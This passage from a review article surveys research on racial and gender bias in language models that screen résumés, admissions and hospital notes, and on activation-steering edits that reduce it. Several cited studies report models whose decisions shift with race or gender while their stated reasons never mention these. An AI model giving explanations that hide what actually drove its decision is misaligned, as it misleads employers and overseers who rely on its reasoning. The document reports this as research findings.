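In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested the same résumés with an automated method. A language model proposed attributes that might affect the decision and wrote paired versions of each résumé that differed in one attribute. The researchers then looked for attributes that shifted decisions but were given as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points, usually without giving gender or race as a reason. These models had to reason before answering, which may be why the gaps were smaller. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't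 ask for any language.

But models sometimes mention race. On one race-related attribute, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. Reading the reasoning might therefore catch some bias in some models, but an employer could not rely on it.

### How the edit works

Karvonen and Marks took their race and gender directions from 116 short scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, which a language model wrote for Tamkin and colleagues' study. They kept this dataset separate from the résumés because Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had found limited transfer between prompt formats.

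At each layer, they took the difference in means over all tokens, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / (σ + 0.0001), u = d / ‖d‖

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average activations, σ lists the standard deviations, and the small constant prevents division by zero. Karvonen and Marks call this whitening, although it rescales each entry separately and, unlike LEACE, doesn't account for correlations between entries. Without this rescaling, an entry with very large values can dominate the direction even if it differs little between the groups relative to its normal variation. Gemma-3 models have exceptionally large activations, and the rescaling reduced the damage to their general performance.

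Suppose the averages differ by (0, 3, −4) and the standard deviations are 1, 1 and 4. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives (0, 3, −1), so the third entry now counts for much less.

While the model runs, the affine edit moves the activation at every token and layer to the midpoint between the groups along both the race and gender directions. The edit therefore changes how the model processes the job description as well as the applicant's name.

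Rescaling can cause the edit to leave some demographic information in the activations. In the example, the group averages differ by (0, 3, −4), but the edit can only move activations along (0, 3, −1). It leaves a difference of (0, −0.9, −2.7) between the groups, which a new linear classifier could still use to tell them apart. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a probe trained on the edited activations, so it is unknown how much demographic information the edit left in the real models.

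The appendices contain one exploratory analysis of the models' internals, but it has a different purpose. Karvonen and Marks estimated how strongly sparse autoencoder latents affected the choice between "Yes" and "No" in simple prompts. Models with more race and gender latents among the influential ones seemed to become more biased in realistic prompts. There were too few models to draw a firm conclusion, and a similar attempt to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. The evidence for the edit is therefore the change in the models' decisions.

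### What happened to the decisions

The edit reduced the average gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. The table shows the race gaps before and after the edit, averaged over the four instructions and calculated from the acceptance rates in the appendices. A positive number means the model accepted Black candidates or, in the college test, candidates linked to historically Black colleges at a higher rate. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

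| Model | Race gap with Meta's details | Race gap with General Motors' details and the top-10% rule | Gap between colleges | Change in overall acceptance rate with Meta's details | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 | −6.8 points | 79.92 → 79.82 (−0.10) |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | −0.3 points | 75.67 → 75.19 (−0.48) |
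| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 | +3.6 points | 77.29 → 76.18 (−1.11) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 | +13.5 points | 73.19 → 69.48 (−3.71) |

The largest average gap left after the edit was Mistral's preference for women with Meta's details, which fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points.

Averaging over four instructions makes the results look a little better than they are, because gaps in opposite directions cancel and an employer will use only one prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, the advantage for women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points under the instruction about hidden assumptions. Under the longest instruction, a 0.5-point advantage for women became a 3.2-point advantage for men. Each group's rate comes from about 222 decisions, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

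The edit also does not control the acceptance rate at which the groups become equal. Mistral accepted 45.5 percent of Black candidates and 33.9 percent of White candidates before the edit, and 32.7 and 33.2 percent after it, so nearly all of the change came from rejecting more Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B instead accepted more candidates from both groups, going from 58.6 percent of Black and 48.3 percent of White candidates to about 67 percent of each.

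Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias. That could explain Mistral's shift, but not why Gemma-3 12B accepted 8.5 points more of the group it already favoured. Besides removing race and gender, the edit probably changed something related to the model's leniency. An employer who interviewed everyone the model accepted would hold a quarter more interviews after the edit. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's overall acceptance rate moved by more than 1.8 points.

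More seriously, nobody checked whether the edited models still preferred stronger applicants to weaker ones. MMLU scores and overall acceptance rates are only indirect evidence of this. A model that answered "Yes" to a random third of résumés would have no demographic gap on average but would be useless for screening.

### From names to colleges

An employer could avoid much of this trouble by deleting names and pronouns before the model sees a résumé, but Karvonen and Marks tested a case where that would not be enough. They removed the personal details and added one line saying that the applicant was an active member of the alumni technology network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown University or Emory University, which are predominantly White. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, and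 the researchers judged all four to be of broadly comparable academic standing.

All four models favoured the historically Black colleges, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B by 7.6 points each. The edit reduced the gap in every model, although its directions came from synthetic scenarios that signalled race far more directly than college names do. The simplest explanation is that the models inferred race from the college and represented it partly along the same direction as race inferred from a name. This is the best evidence in the study that the edit does more than cancel the effect of particular names. It would be hard to get the same result by editing the text, because deleting every college would also remove information an employer may legitimately want.

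Other explanations are possible. A college's name can signal prestige, region and academic focus as well as race, and Morehouse is a men's college. If the synthetic race direction also captured some of these traits, the edit would shrink the gap even if race were only part of the cause. An edit that made the models less sensitive to small details of any kind would shrink it too. Karvonen and Marks report no comparison with an edit of the same size along random directions, which would help rule this out. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for Mistral, which lost only a tenth of a point on MMLU. It is harder to dismiss for Gemma-3 12B, where the edit turned a preference for the historically Black colleges into a 2.1-point preference for the others.

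The transfer from synthetic scenarios to real résumés is impressive, but the tests cover a narrow version of hiring. They include only Black and White candidates and only men and women. They do not cover bias based on age, disability or pregnancy, or check whether bias differs for combinations of groups, such as Black women. The prompts describe the company's culture at length but barely describe the job. The model judges each applicant separately, whereas recruiters often rank candidates against one another and then interview them.

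A human recruiter later in the process may not correct a biased first screen. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI assistant that preferred certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the assistant's recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. If recruiters behave the same way, reducing bias in the first screen could make a real difference to who gets hired, but no one has measured this for an edited model.

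### Steering methods tested on other tasks

Other researchers have proposed edits with similar aims, but tested them on tasks less like hiring. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, tried to intervene only when a model is about to give a biased answer. They trained a linear classifier to detect such cases from the last token's activation at one middle layer. When it detects bias, FairSteer adds a fixed vector to that activation.

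Li and colleagues built the vector from 110 pairs of prompts taken from BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. In one example, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have arranged a meeting, and the question is who forgot about it. One prompt in the pair ends with the stereotyped answer, the older person, and the other ends with "Not enough information". The vector is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

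FairSteer raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ from 71.0 to 90.2 percent and Llama 2 13B's from 48.6 to 74.0 percent. When Li and colleagues added the vector to every question instead of using the classifier to decide when to add it, Llama 3's accuracy fell to 62.2 percent, which is lower than without FairSteer. On UnQover, a separate set of stereotype questions, FairSteer raised Llama 3's accuracy from 20.8 to 58.0 percent.

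The implications for résumés are unclear. The vector points from a stereotyped answer towards a neutral one, rather than along a race or gender direction, so it may partly represent a general tendency to say that the answer can't be determined. That answer is often correct on BBQ, but a résumé screener has to choose between "Yes" and "No". FairSteer's small MMLU losses, at most 0.4 points, offer limited reassurance because the classifier's data included 10,266 MMLU examples, so it may have learned not to steer the model on similar questions.

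Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, developed a method for finding a gender direction without labelled texts. They asked a model which gender a sentence describes and recorded s, the probability of female words minus the probability of male words. Sentences with s close to zero gave a neutral average activation, h₀. For the sentences that the model associated with women, they then calculated

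v_female = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s

where h is a sentence's activation. The most strongly gendered sentences therefore count the most. They did the same for men, scaled both results to length one, and subtracted one from the other. The edit removes an activation's position along this direction at a single layer.

The edit reduced bias, measured as the root mean square of s, in all eight models tested. Bias fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo 12B, but only to 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B, where editing with a direction computed from the ordinary difference in means left it at 0.60. This score is a doubtful measure of fairness because half of the sentences kept their gendered words, and for those a score near zero means that the model's output no longer reflects a gender that is plain from the text.

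The same study includes a test a little closer to employment. Cyberey and colleagues gave Qwen-1.8B a first name and a workplace and asked for the person's job. Before the edit, the model's answers for men's and women's names differed most on titles such as "software engineer", "nurse" and "doctor". After an adjustment for the change of task, the edit narrowed most of the largest differences. A later version of the paper, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), reports that the method also works for racial bias. But guessing someone's job from a name is a different task from deciding whether to interview them.

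### Equal outcomes and hidden dependence

A model may still be sensitive to race when its decisions differ little between racial groups. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test with 100 pairs of applicants who differed only in a name associated with one race. The model approved 32 applicants with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. But almost all of the 32 approvals became rejections when the researchers pushed those applicants' activations strongly towards the average for Black-associated names. This worked in layers 18 to 24 but not in the early or late layers, even though the difference between the groups was strong in the late layers. Editing only one layer could therefore remove a lot of demographic information without changing any decisions, which is a reason to edit every layer. However, the push was large and may have produced activations that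 no real application would.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) turned this kind of intervention into an audit in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They delete explicit mentions of race or gender from the prompt, move the activation to a neutral point, and then shift it in small steps towards one group or the other. The slope of the model's output across these steps measures its sensitivity to the concept. They applied the audit to simulated court, credit, university admissions and medical decisions. In the credit task, changing the gender stated in the prompt moved Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of bad credit by less than 1 point, but the audit found a sensitivity of about 5 points, which disadvantaged men.

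The audit also has a problem, which is that its results depend on how race is tested. In the court task, the legal model Saul-7B had a race sensitivity of 19.7 points with a direction taken from dialect and 4.6 points with one taken from writing about racial identity. Both results implied more convictions for Black defendants. But stating the defendant's race in the prompt had the opposite effect, lowering convictions for Black defendants by 14.7 points relative to White ones. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that prompt-based tests are unreliable, because their two directions never disagreed about which group was worse off. But dialect, racial labels and internal directions may carry different information, in which case no single test can replace the others.

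Reducing the internal difference can make outcomes less equal. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports this in language models that recommend items to users. Removing a gender direction at each layer made the models' activations less sensitive to gender, but their recommendations for men and women diverged more. The paper suggests that the edit destabilised the process that generates recommendations. Karvonen and Marks found that hiring decisions became more equal, but did not establish how much the edited models still represent race. Auditing those models with a separately derived race direction would show whether race can still affect their decisions by another route.

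## Do the edits carry over to new prompts and harder tasks?

The edit that Karvonen and Marks used worked on real résumés even though its directions came from short synthetic scenarios. Edits in two other studies of racial bias worked much less well when the prompt or the task changed. Nguyen and Tan edited small models that made admissions and hiring decisions, and Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, edited models that read hospital records.

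### Learning a race subspace from decisions

Nguyen and Tan wrote two synthetic tasks. In the admissions task, a model decides whether one of 20 universities should admit an applicant, based on the applicant's name, grades, campus clubs and recommendation letters. In the hiring task, it decides whether to hire an applicant for one of 40 jobs, based on name, years of experience, degree and referrals. Each name suggests that the applicant is Asian, Black, Latino or White. Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62 percent of White applicants and just under 50 percent of Black ones, although the prompt gave the university's acceptance rate as 1 percent. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B hired 83 percent of Asian applicants and 50 percent of White ones.

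To measure bias, the researchers gave the model each profile under all four races, counted "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and took the standard deviation of the four decisions. The BiasScore is the average of these standard deviations over all profiles, multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile splits two against two. Opposite errors don't cancel out in this score, as they can in an average gap.

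The researchers then looked for race inside the models with distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It searches for a subspace, which is a set of several directions, and chooses it by its effect on the model's answers. One pair in the data consists of Scott, who has good grades and eight clubs, and Deandre, who has poor grades and none. The model answers "Yes" for Scott. When it sees Scott's qualifications under Deandre's name, it answers "No". The search tries to get the same "No" without changing the name in the prompt, by replacing part of Scott's activation with the matching part of Deandre's:

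h′ = (h_Scott − P h_Scott) + P h_Deandre

P is the projection onto the candidate subspace. The bracketed term keeps the part of Scott's activation outside the subspace, and the last term adds the part of Deandre's activation inside it. A subspace that encoded grades as well as race would also produce a "No" here, but it would tend to fail on other pairs. In one such pair, replacing Gustavo's race with Mei's should change his rejection to an acceptance, even though her grades are much worse than his. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace over about 2,000 such pairs until the swaps give the right answer as often as possible.

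*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version of the method that also learns the number of directions in the subspace. But Nguyen and Tan got their best results by fixing that number at 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. On new pairs, the swap gave the right answer up to 85 percent of the time for Gemma and 72 percent for Llama. The data was balanced so that guessing would be right about half the time. The swap always worked best at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

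To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's values inside the subspace with the average over applicants of all races, at the last token of one layer. Gemma's BiasScore fell from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring, and its overall acceptance rates rose by 5.0 and 2.3 points. Setting the values to zero instead lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60. In hiring, it made Gemma reject every applicant, which gives a perfect score of 0, so the BiasScore means little without the acceptance rate.

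Llama's results were worse. Its admissions score fell from 14.20 to 9.58, but its hiring score rose from 26.79 to 37.84. The edit reversed the bias, so Llama now hired 84.5 percent of White applicants and fewer than 20 percent of Asian ones. This happened on the task the researchers had used to find the subspace, before any test of transfer.

### Changing the format

Nguyen and Tan next tested Gemma's admissions subspace in three new settings. The first was the hiring task, where averaging reduced the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised acceptance by 4.3 points. They count this as a success, but removing 500 random directions also reduced the score, to 3.95, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race.

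The second setting presented the same admissions details as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The edit lowered the score from 9.50 to 3.11, but only because Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41 to 4 percent. In the third setting, the prompt stated the applicant's race, and Gemma admitted 71 percent of Latino applicants and 19 percent of White ones, a very different bias from the one names produced. The edit lowered the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but replacing the whole activation with an average did about as well, at 5.05. For Llama, the edit failed in every new setting the researchers tried.

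When Nguyen and Tan swapped values between applicants in the list format, the subspace from the paragraph format did no better than a random one at producing the right decisions. This swap test is better evidence than the collapse in acceptance that the model represents race differently in a list, because the edit could have caused the collapse by damaging something else.

However, the list prompt also differed in its stated acceptance rate (20 percent instead of 1 percent) and in its instruction to "consider carefully" instead of to be "very selective". Any of these differences could have affected how Gemma used the applicant's race. The failure also went only one way, since a subspace learned from lists reduced bias in paragraphs from 10.94 to 6.44 with little change in acceptance. Nguyen and Tan call this puzzling. If Gemma used unrelated representations of race for the two formats, neither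 subspace should have worked on the other format.

### A latent for race in medical records

Ahsan and Wallace studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. They ran discharge summaries, the notes a hospital writes when a patient leaves, through the models and applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layers. For each note, they recorded each latent's highest value on any token, then trained a linear probe to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or white.

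The most predictive latent in each model was one for the term "African-American". Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The AUROC is the probability that the latent is higher on a randomly chosen Black patient's note than on a white patient's, so 0.5 would be chance. Only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race, so the latent must respond to other things that are more common in Black patients' notes. These included medical topics such as preterm labour, as well as cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

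A latent can mean different things in different kinds of text. A public database labelled one latent as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it activated on heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore relabelled the latents using clinical text. A researcher who picks latents by labels based on ordinary web text could easily edit the wrong ones.

To test whether the race latent affects the models' answers, the researchers increased its value while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing a latent for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. As in the hiring tests, race never appeared as a reason in the models'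 explanations.

These effects are very large, but they probably overstate how much the models rely on race. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the edit partly by how many "Yes" answers it produced on a separate set of summaries. The latent also responds to mentions of jail and gunshot wounds, so increasing it may have suggested violence directly. The comparison with white patients is also inexact, because the researchers could not find a suitable latent at the middle layer and used later layers instead.

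### From invented patients to clinical decisions

Ahsan and Wallace first tried to reduce bias on an easy task, in which the model invents a short description of a patient with a given condition. They set the race latent to zero and compared the results with those from instructing the model to avoid stereotyped demographics. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black, based on 500 descriptions per condition.

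| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma-2 2B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2 2B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2 9B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The edit beat the instruction every time, but the test favoured the edit. Ahsan and Wallace had picked conditions that strongly activated the latent. The task also asks the model to write down a race, and removing a latent for "African-American" should make the model less likely to write those words. It is much harder to stop race from influencing a decision about something else.

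The next tests required such decisions. The model read a real summary of a hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. Each summary came in two versions that differed only in whether they called the patient African-American or white. Both models also answered questions from Q-Pain, a set of written cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace subtracted the model's logit for "No" from its logit for "Yes", where logits are the scores that a model converts to probabilities. The largest racial gap was for uterine fibroids, where calling the patient African-American raised this difference by 0.51, which multiplied the odds of "Yes" by about 1.7. The other gaps were between 0.15 and 0.20. In Q-Pain, the smaller model was more willing to give medication to Black patients and the larger one was less willing.

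This time the researchers set all the race-related latents they could find to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The difference between "Yes" and "No", which describes the model's answer as a whole, changed by at most 2.9 percent. The racial gap, a more direct measure of bias, fell by 0.05 for uterine fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and did not change in the other three tests. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap significantly in four of the five tests. In the cocaine test, this instruction overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients.

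Instructions don't always work better in medicine, though. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing the patient's stated gender changed the answer in 9.7 percent of cases for gout and 53.5 percent for hypertension, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Two instructions, one to judge objectively and one to judge only on clinical findings, caused net losses of 83 and 126 correct answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning caused a net loss of 6,206.

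Internal steering did little better in the same study. Adding a fixed vector at one layer produced a net gain of 3 correct answers, and FairSteer, which adds its vector only when a classifier detects bias, gained 19. Both methods used training examples from this task, so poor transfer does not explain their small gains. Sakib and colleagues got a net gain of 146 on the same notes by tracking how the model's preference for "Yes" or "No" changes across its layers, and adjusting the final scores only when that pattern suggests a correction is likely to help. On the full set of notes, this reduced the share of answers that depended on gender only from 25.1 to 21.5 percent.

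### Why did the hiring edit carry over?

The three studies of race differ in almost every respect.

| | Résumé screening | Admissions and hiring profiles | Clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 and 3 billion | 2 and 9 billion |
| What the edit changes | One direction each for race and gender | 500 or 1,000 directions | Seven or nine latents |
| How the researchers chose it | Difference in means | Effect on the model's decisions | Labels of the latents |
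| Where it applies | Every token and layer | Last token of one layer | One middle layer, or five layers from the middle onwards |
| New value | Midpoint between groups | Average over applicants | Zero |
| Result beyond the original data | Small gaps, including with college names | Mixed on a new task, failure with a new format | Almost no change |

A few latents may capture less of a model's representation of race than a difference-in-means direction, which averages over everything that differs between two groups. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found that such a direction could reverse the mortgage decisions of Gemma-3 12B, one of the models in the hiring study. But when the researchers searched four layers for latents that differed between Black-associated and White-associated names, the latents they found had no recognisable connection with race. They suggest that race is spread over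 many latents, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 entries is too small to isolate it. Ahsan and Wallace used dictionaries of the same size. However, neither study compared the two kinds of edit on the same decisions, and editing more directions is not enough, since Nguyen and Tan changed a quarter of Gemma's dimensions and the edit still failed on a list.

The way they chose those directions may be part of the problem. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied simple relations between words, such as opposites. They built one set of vectors from the attention heads that had the most effect on the model's answers. For the same relation, the vector from open-ended prompts was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice prompts. Using the multiple-choice vector to steer a model towards the opposite of "salty" mostly raised the probability of an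 opening bracket. Vectors from heads that represented the relation similarly in every format had smaller effects but transferred better. Distributed alignment search also selects for effect on the answer, which a difference in means doesn't, so it may pick up how a particular prompt turns race into a "Yes" or "No". The parallel is only suggestive, because Opiełka and colleagues did not study race.

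The number of layers probably matters too, since later layers can read the name again after an edit at one layer. One of Nguyen and Tan's control experiments suggests that this happens. They replaced Gemma's entire last-token activation at layer 10 with an average over a batch of applicants, and the admission rate for each race moved by less than 2 points. The averaged activation no longer distinguished one applicant from another, so later layers must have recovered the details from other tokens. (It is then hard to explain why averaging only the race subspace at the same place worked so much better.)

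Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, come closest to testing the number of layers separately. They copied activations from sentences such as "The patient is Male" into OLMo-7B, an open model, while it invented patients. Copying into one layer and scaling up the values changed the gender of every patient in the two conditions they tested. Changing one layer had less effect on race, but the effect grew when they also changed up to five layers on either side. However, they added a race rather than removing one, and they tested only the easy task of inventing patients.

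On clinical decisions, Ahsan and Wallace found no improvement from zeroing latents in five layers instead of one. The largest change was 3.0 percent. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because all five layers were in the middle of the network or just after it. By then, the word "African-American" may already have affected how the model represented the rest of the note. The hiring edit starts at the first layer, so it can act before this happens.

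Model size is a weaker explanation. The largest model in the clinical study, with 9 billion parameters, is not much smaller than the smallest in the hiring study, with 12 billion. Zeroing latents had almost no effect on either clinical model on Q-Pain, the only task both attempted. Format also strongly affected the vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models may still tolerate edits better, but size alone is unlikely to explain why one edit transferred and the others did not.

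Ahsan and Wallace's explanation is that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in complex tasks. If a model represents cocaine use partly as a sign of race, removing only the explicit race latents leaves that association in place, and removing the cocaine latent deletes a medical fact. Information technology résumés contain fewer facts of this kind, so hiring could be an easier case. Entanglement affects the clinical test less than it might seem, because the two versions of each note were identical except for the patient's race. Any gap between the model's outputs had to start from the stated race, although it could then have spread into the model's representation of the medical facts.

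No study has varied all these factors separately on one task. The most informative next experiment would be to apply the hiring edit, at every layer, to Gemma-2 9B processing the same hospital notes. If the racial gap disappeared, the problem was probably the choice of latents or layers, whereas entanglement would be a much more likely explanation if the gap remained. Until then, the best guess seems to be that the clinical edit was too narrow, because it removed only a few dictionary entries and began halfway through the network.

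### What a convincing transfer test needs

Researchers should test the edit on prompts they did not use to find the direction or choose the edit's strength. Even minor rephrasing is worth testing, because *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering vectors often generalised poorly to it. Researchers should also change one thing at a time. Nguyen and Tan's list prompt also changed the acceptance rate and instructions, which made its results harder to interpret.

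An edit learned from names should also be tested on prompts that signal race through college affiliations, direct statements or dialect. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tests a different kind of debiasing method this way, using several ways of stating a user's identity as well as real user prompts. Dialect would be a demanding test because the signal is spread over the whole text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), steering reduced one measure of bias against the dialect by 7 to 21 percent across six models, and did better than prompting on every measure. But the steering direction came from dialect examples, so it remains unknown whether a direction learned from names would work on dialect.

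A realistic task should have correct answers, because otherwise a model can become fair by ignoring the evidence. Hospital notes with confirmed diagnoses are better for this than résumés with no record of who was qualified. The results should include overall acceptance rates or accuracy alongside the bias score, so that a model that rejects everyone doesn't count as a success. They should also include the effect of edits of the same size along random directions, because such edits explained much of the apparent transfer from admissions to hiring.

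Tests should also compare the edit with a good instruction on the same new prompts. The instruction should get as much tuning as the edit, and the tests should include several wordings of it, since one wording can work in one medical task and overcorrect in another.

Finally, researchers should measure success with a different metric from the one they used to choose the edit. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) rewrote climate messages aimed at different demographic groups to shrink the gap on one index of persuasive language, but this increased the differences in tone and style that two independent AI evaluators found. An internal edit could fail in the same way if researchers tuned it on the gap in "Yes" answers and then reported only that gap.

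## Can stereotypes be removed while the model still recognises demographic groups?

The edits in the last two sections aimed to stop race and gender from affecting a decision at all. This makes sense for résumé screening, because an applicant's name has no bearing on whether they can do the job. But people also ask the same models about military conscription, religious dress at work and medical symptoms, where the right answer can depend on a person's sex or religion. Some researchers therefore want to remove the influence of demographics only where they are irrelevant.

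### The case for blindness

A swap test can check whether a model follows the simple rule of treating everyone alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness needs more, but they acknowledge that this rule is convenient to test. They also concede that recent US law has moved towards it, as in the Supreme Court's decision against Harvard's race-conscious admissions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, also want models to recognise group differences, but they accept that equal treatment guards against arbitrary discrimination.

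Under any weaker rule, somebody has to decide which differences matter. Wang and colleagues tried prompts that encouraged models to recognise group differences. The models recognised more real differences but got worse at treating groups alike where they should.

Linear erasure also has a technical advantage because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. No comparable guarantee covers an edit that leaves information about race readable and blocks only its misuse. A later layer could still use that information in a situation nobody tested.

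### The case for awareness

Others point to cases where treating groups identically gives the wrong answer. The US draft applies to men but not women. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab, but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues report that Claude described the military's fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Google's Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. Recognising discrimination also requires knowing who belongs to which group.

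Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike. They wrote eight new ones, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer is to distinguish between two groups and 1,000 where it is to treat them the same. DiffAware is the share of the questions calling for a distinction that the model gets right. CtxtAware falls when the model also makes distinctions in questions that call for equal treatment. If a model correctly picks out a group in 600 questions and wrongly picks one out in 200 that call for equal treatment, its DiffAware is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6, and its CtxtAware is 600 / 800, or 0.75.

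Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on the older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Telling models to avoid bias lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every test. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

Four of the eight benchmarks concern facts or law, and their results are hard to dismiss. The other four depend on values. One is about whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black or White Americans among postsecondary teachers, and it counts "no effort is needed" as wrong. An opponent of affirmative action would disagree with that scoring. Wang and colleagues let users choose the benchmarks that fit their values.

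A low DiffAware score doesn't prove that a model can't recognise when groups should be treated differently. Zhang and colleagues asked models to decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment before answering. This gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But some of the gain may come from models choosing "different" too often. Llama 3 8B chose it for at least 98.9 percent of the questions on every benchmark, although half of them called for equal treatment, and such mistakes don't lower the DiffAware score.

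### When a model overlooks race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) suggest that removing awareness of race could make bias worse. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta had trained further to behave as a safe assistant. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. Alignment reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 percent, but raised them on the implicit prompts from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where random pairing would give 50 percent.

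"Black" and "white" can mean races or colours. To find out which meaning the model represented, Sun and colleagues took the activations of these words in the smaller Llama 3 8B and copied them into a second prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned version shifted the answer towards colour, while those from the base version favoured neither meaning strongly. When the implicit prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned 70B model gave biased answers only 38.5 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's training against racial bias takes effect only if the model represents the prompt as being about race.

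Making the model more aware of race reduced its bias, which supports this explanation. Replacing the activations of "black" and "white" in aligned Llama 3 8B with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms cut biased pairings to 42.4 percent. It also reduced explicit bias, but when all layers or only the late ones were fine-tuned, about 17 percent of responses gave no clear answer.

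This is a good reason to be careful about deleting race from a model, but the evidence is narrow. If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect what people associate with the colour. Sun and colleagues still count the pairing as bias because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. They also tested only adding awareness of race, not removing it from prompts where race was already clear. When Karvonen and Marks removed it from prompts with named applicants, the gaps between groups shrank.

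### Names as a control

Shan and Mueller tested the selective approach by trying to stop Google's Gemma-2 models from linking professions to demographic groups while preserving the models' ability to tell which group a name suggests.

Each of the 523 prompts listed eight names or eight professions and told the model to write a label after each one. The labels were race or gender for names, and race, gender or level of education for professions. The prompts used 41 professions and 400 names, 50 for each combination of two genders and four races (Black, White, Asian and Hispanic). Accuracy on names is the control, because names do carry information about race and gender. Before any edit, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the expected race for 94.9 percent of names and the expected gender for 87.3 percent. The 2-billion-parameter model gave the expected race for only 61.8 percent, so the main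 results come from the larger model.

A profession has no correct race or gender. Shan and Mueller therefore measured how far the model's labels for each profession were from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(c) · log₂(P(c) / R(c))

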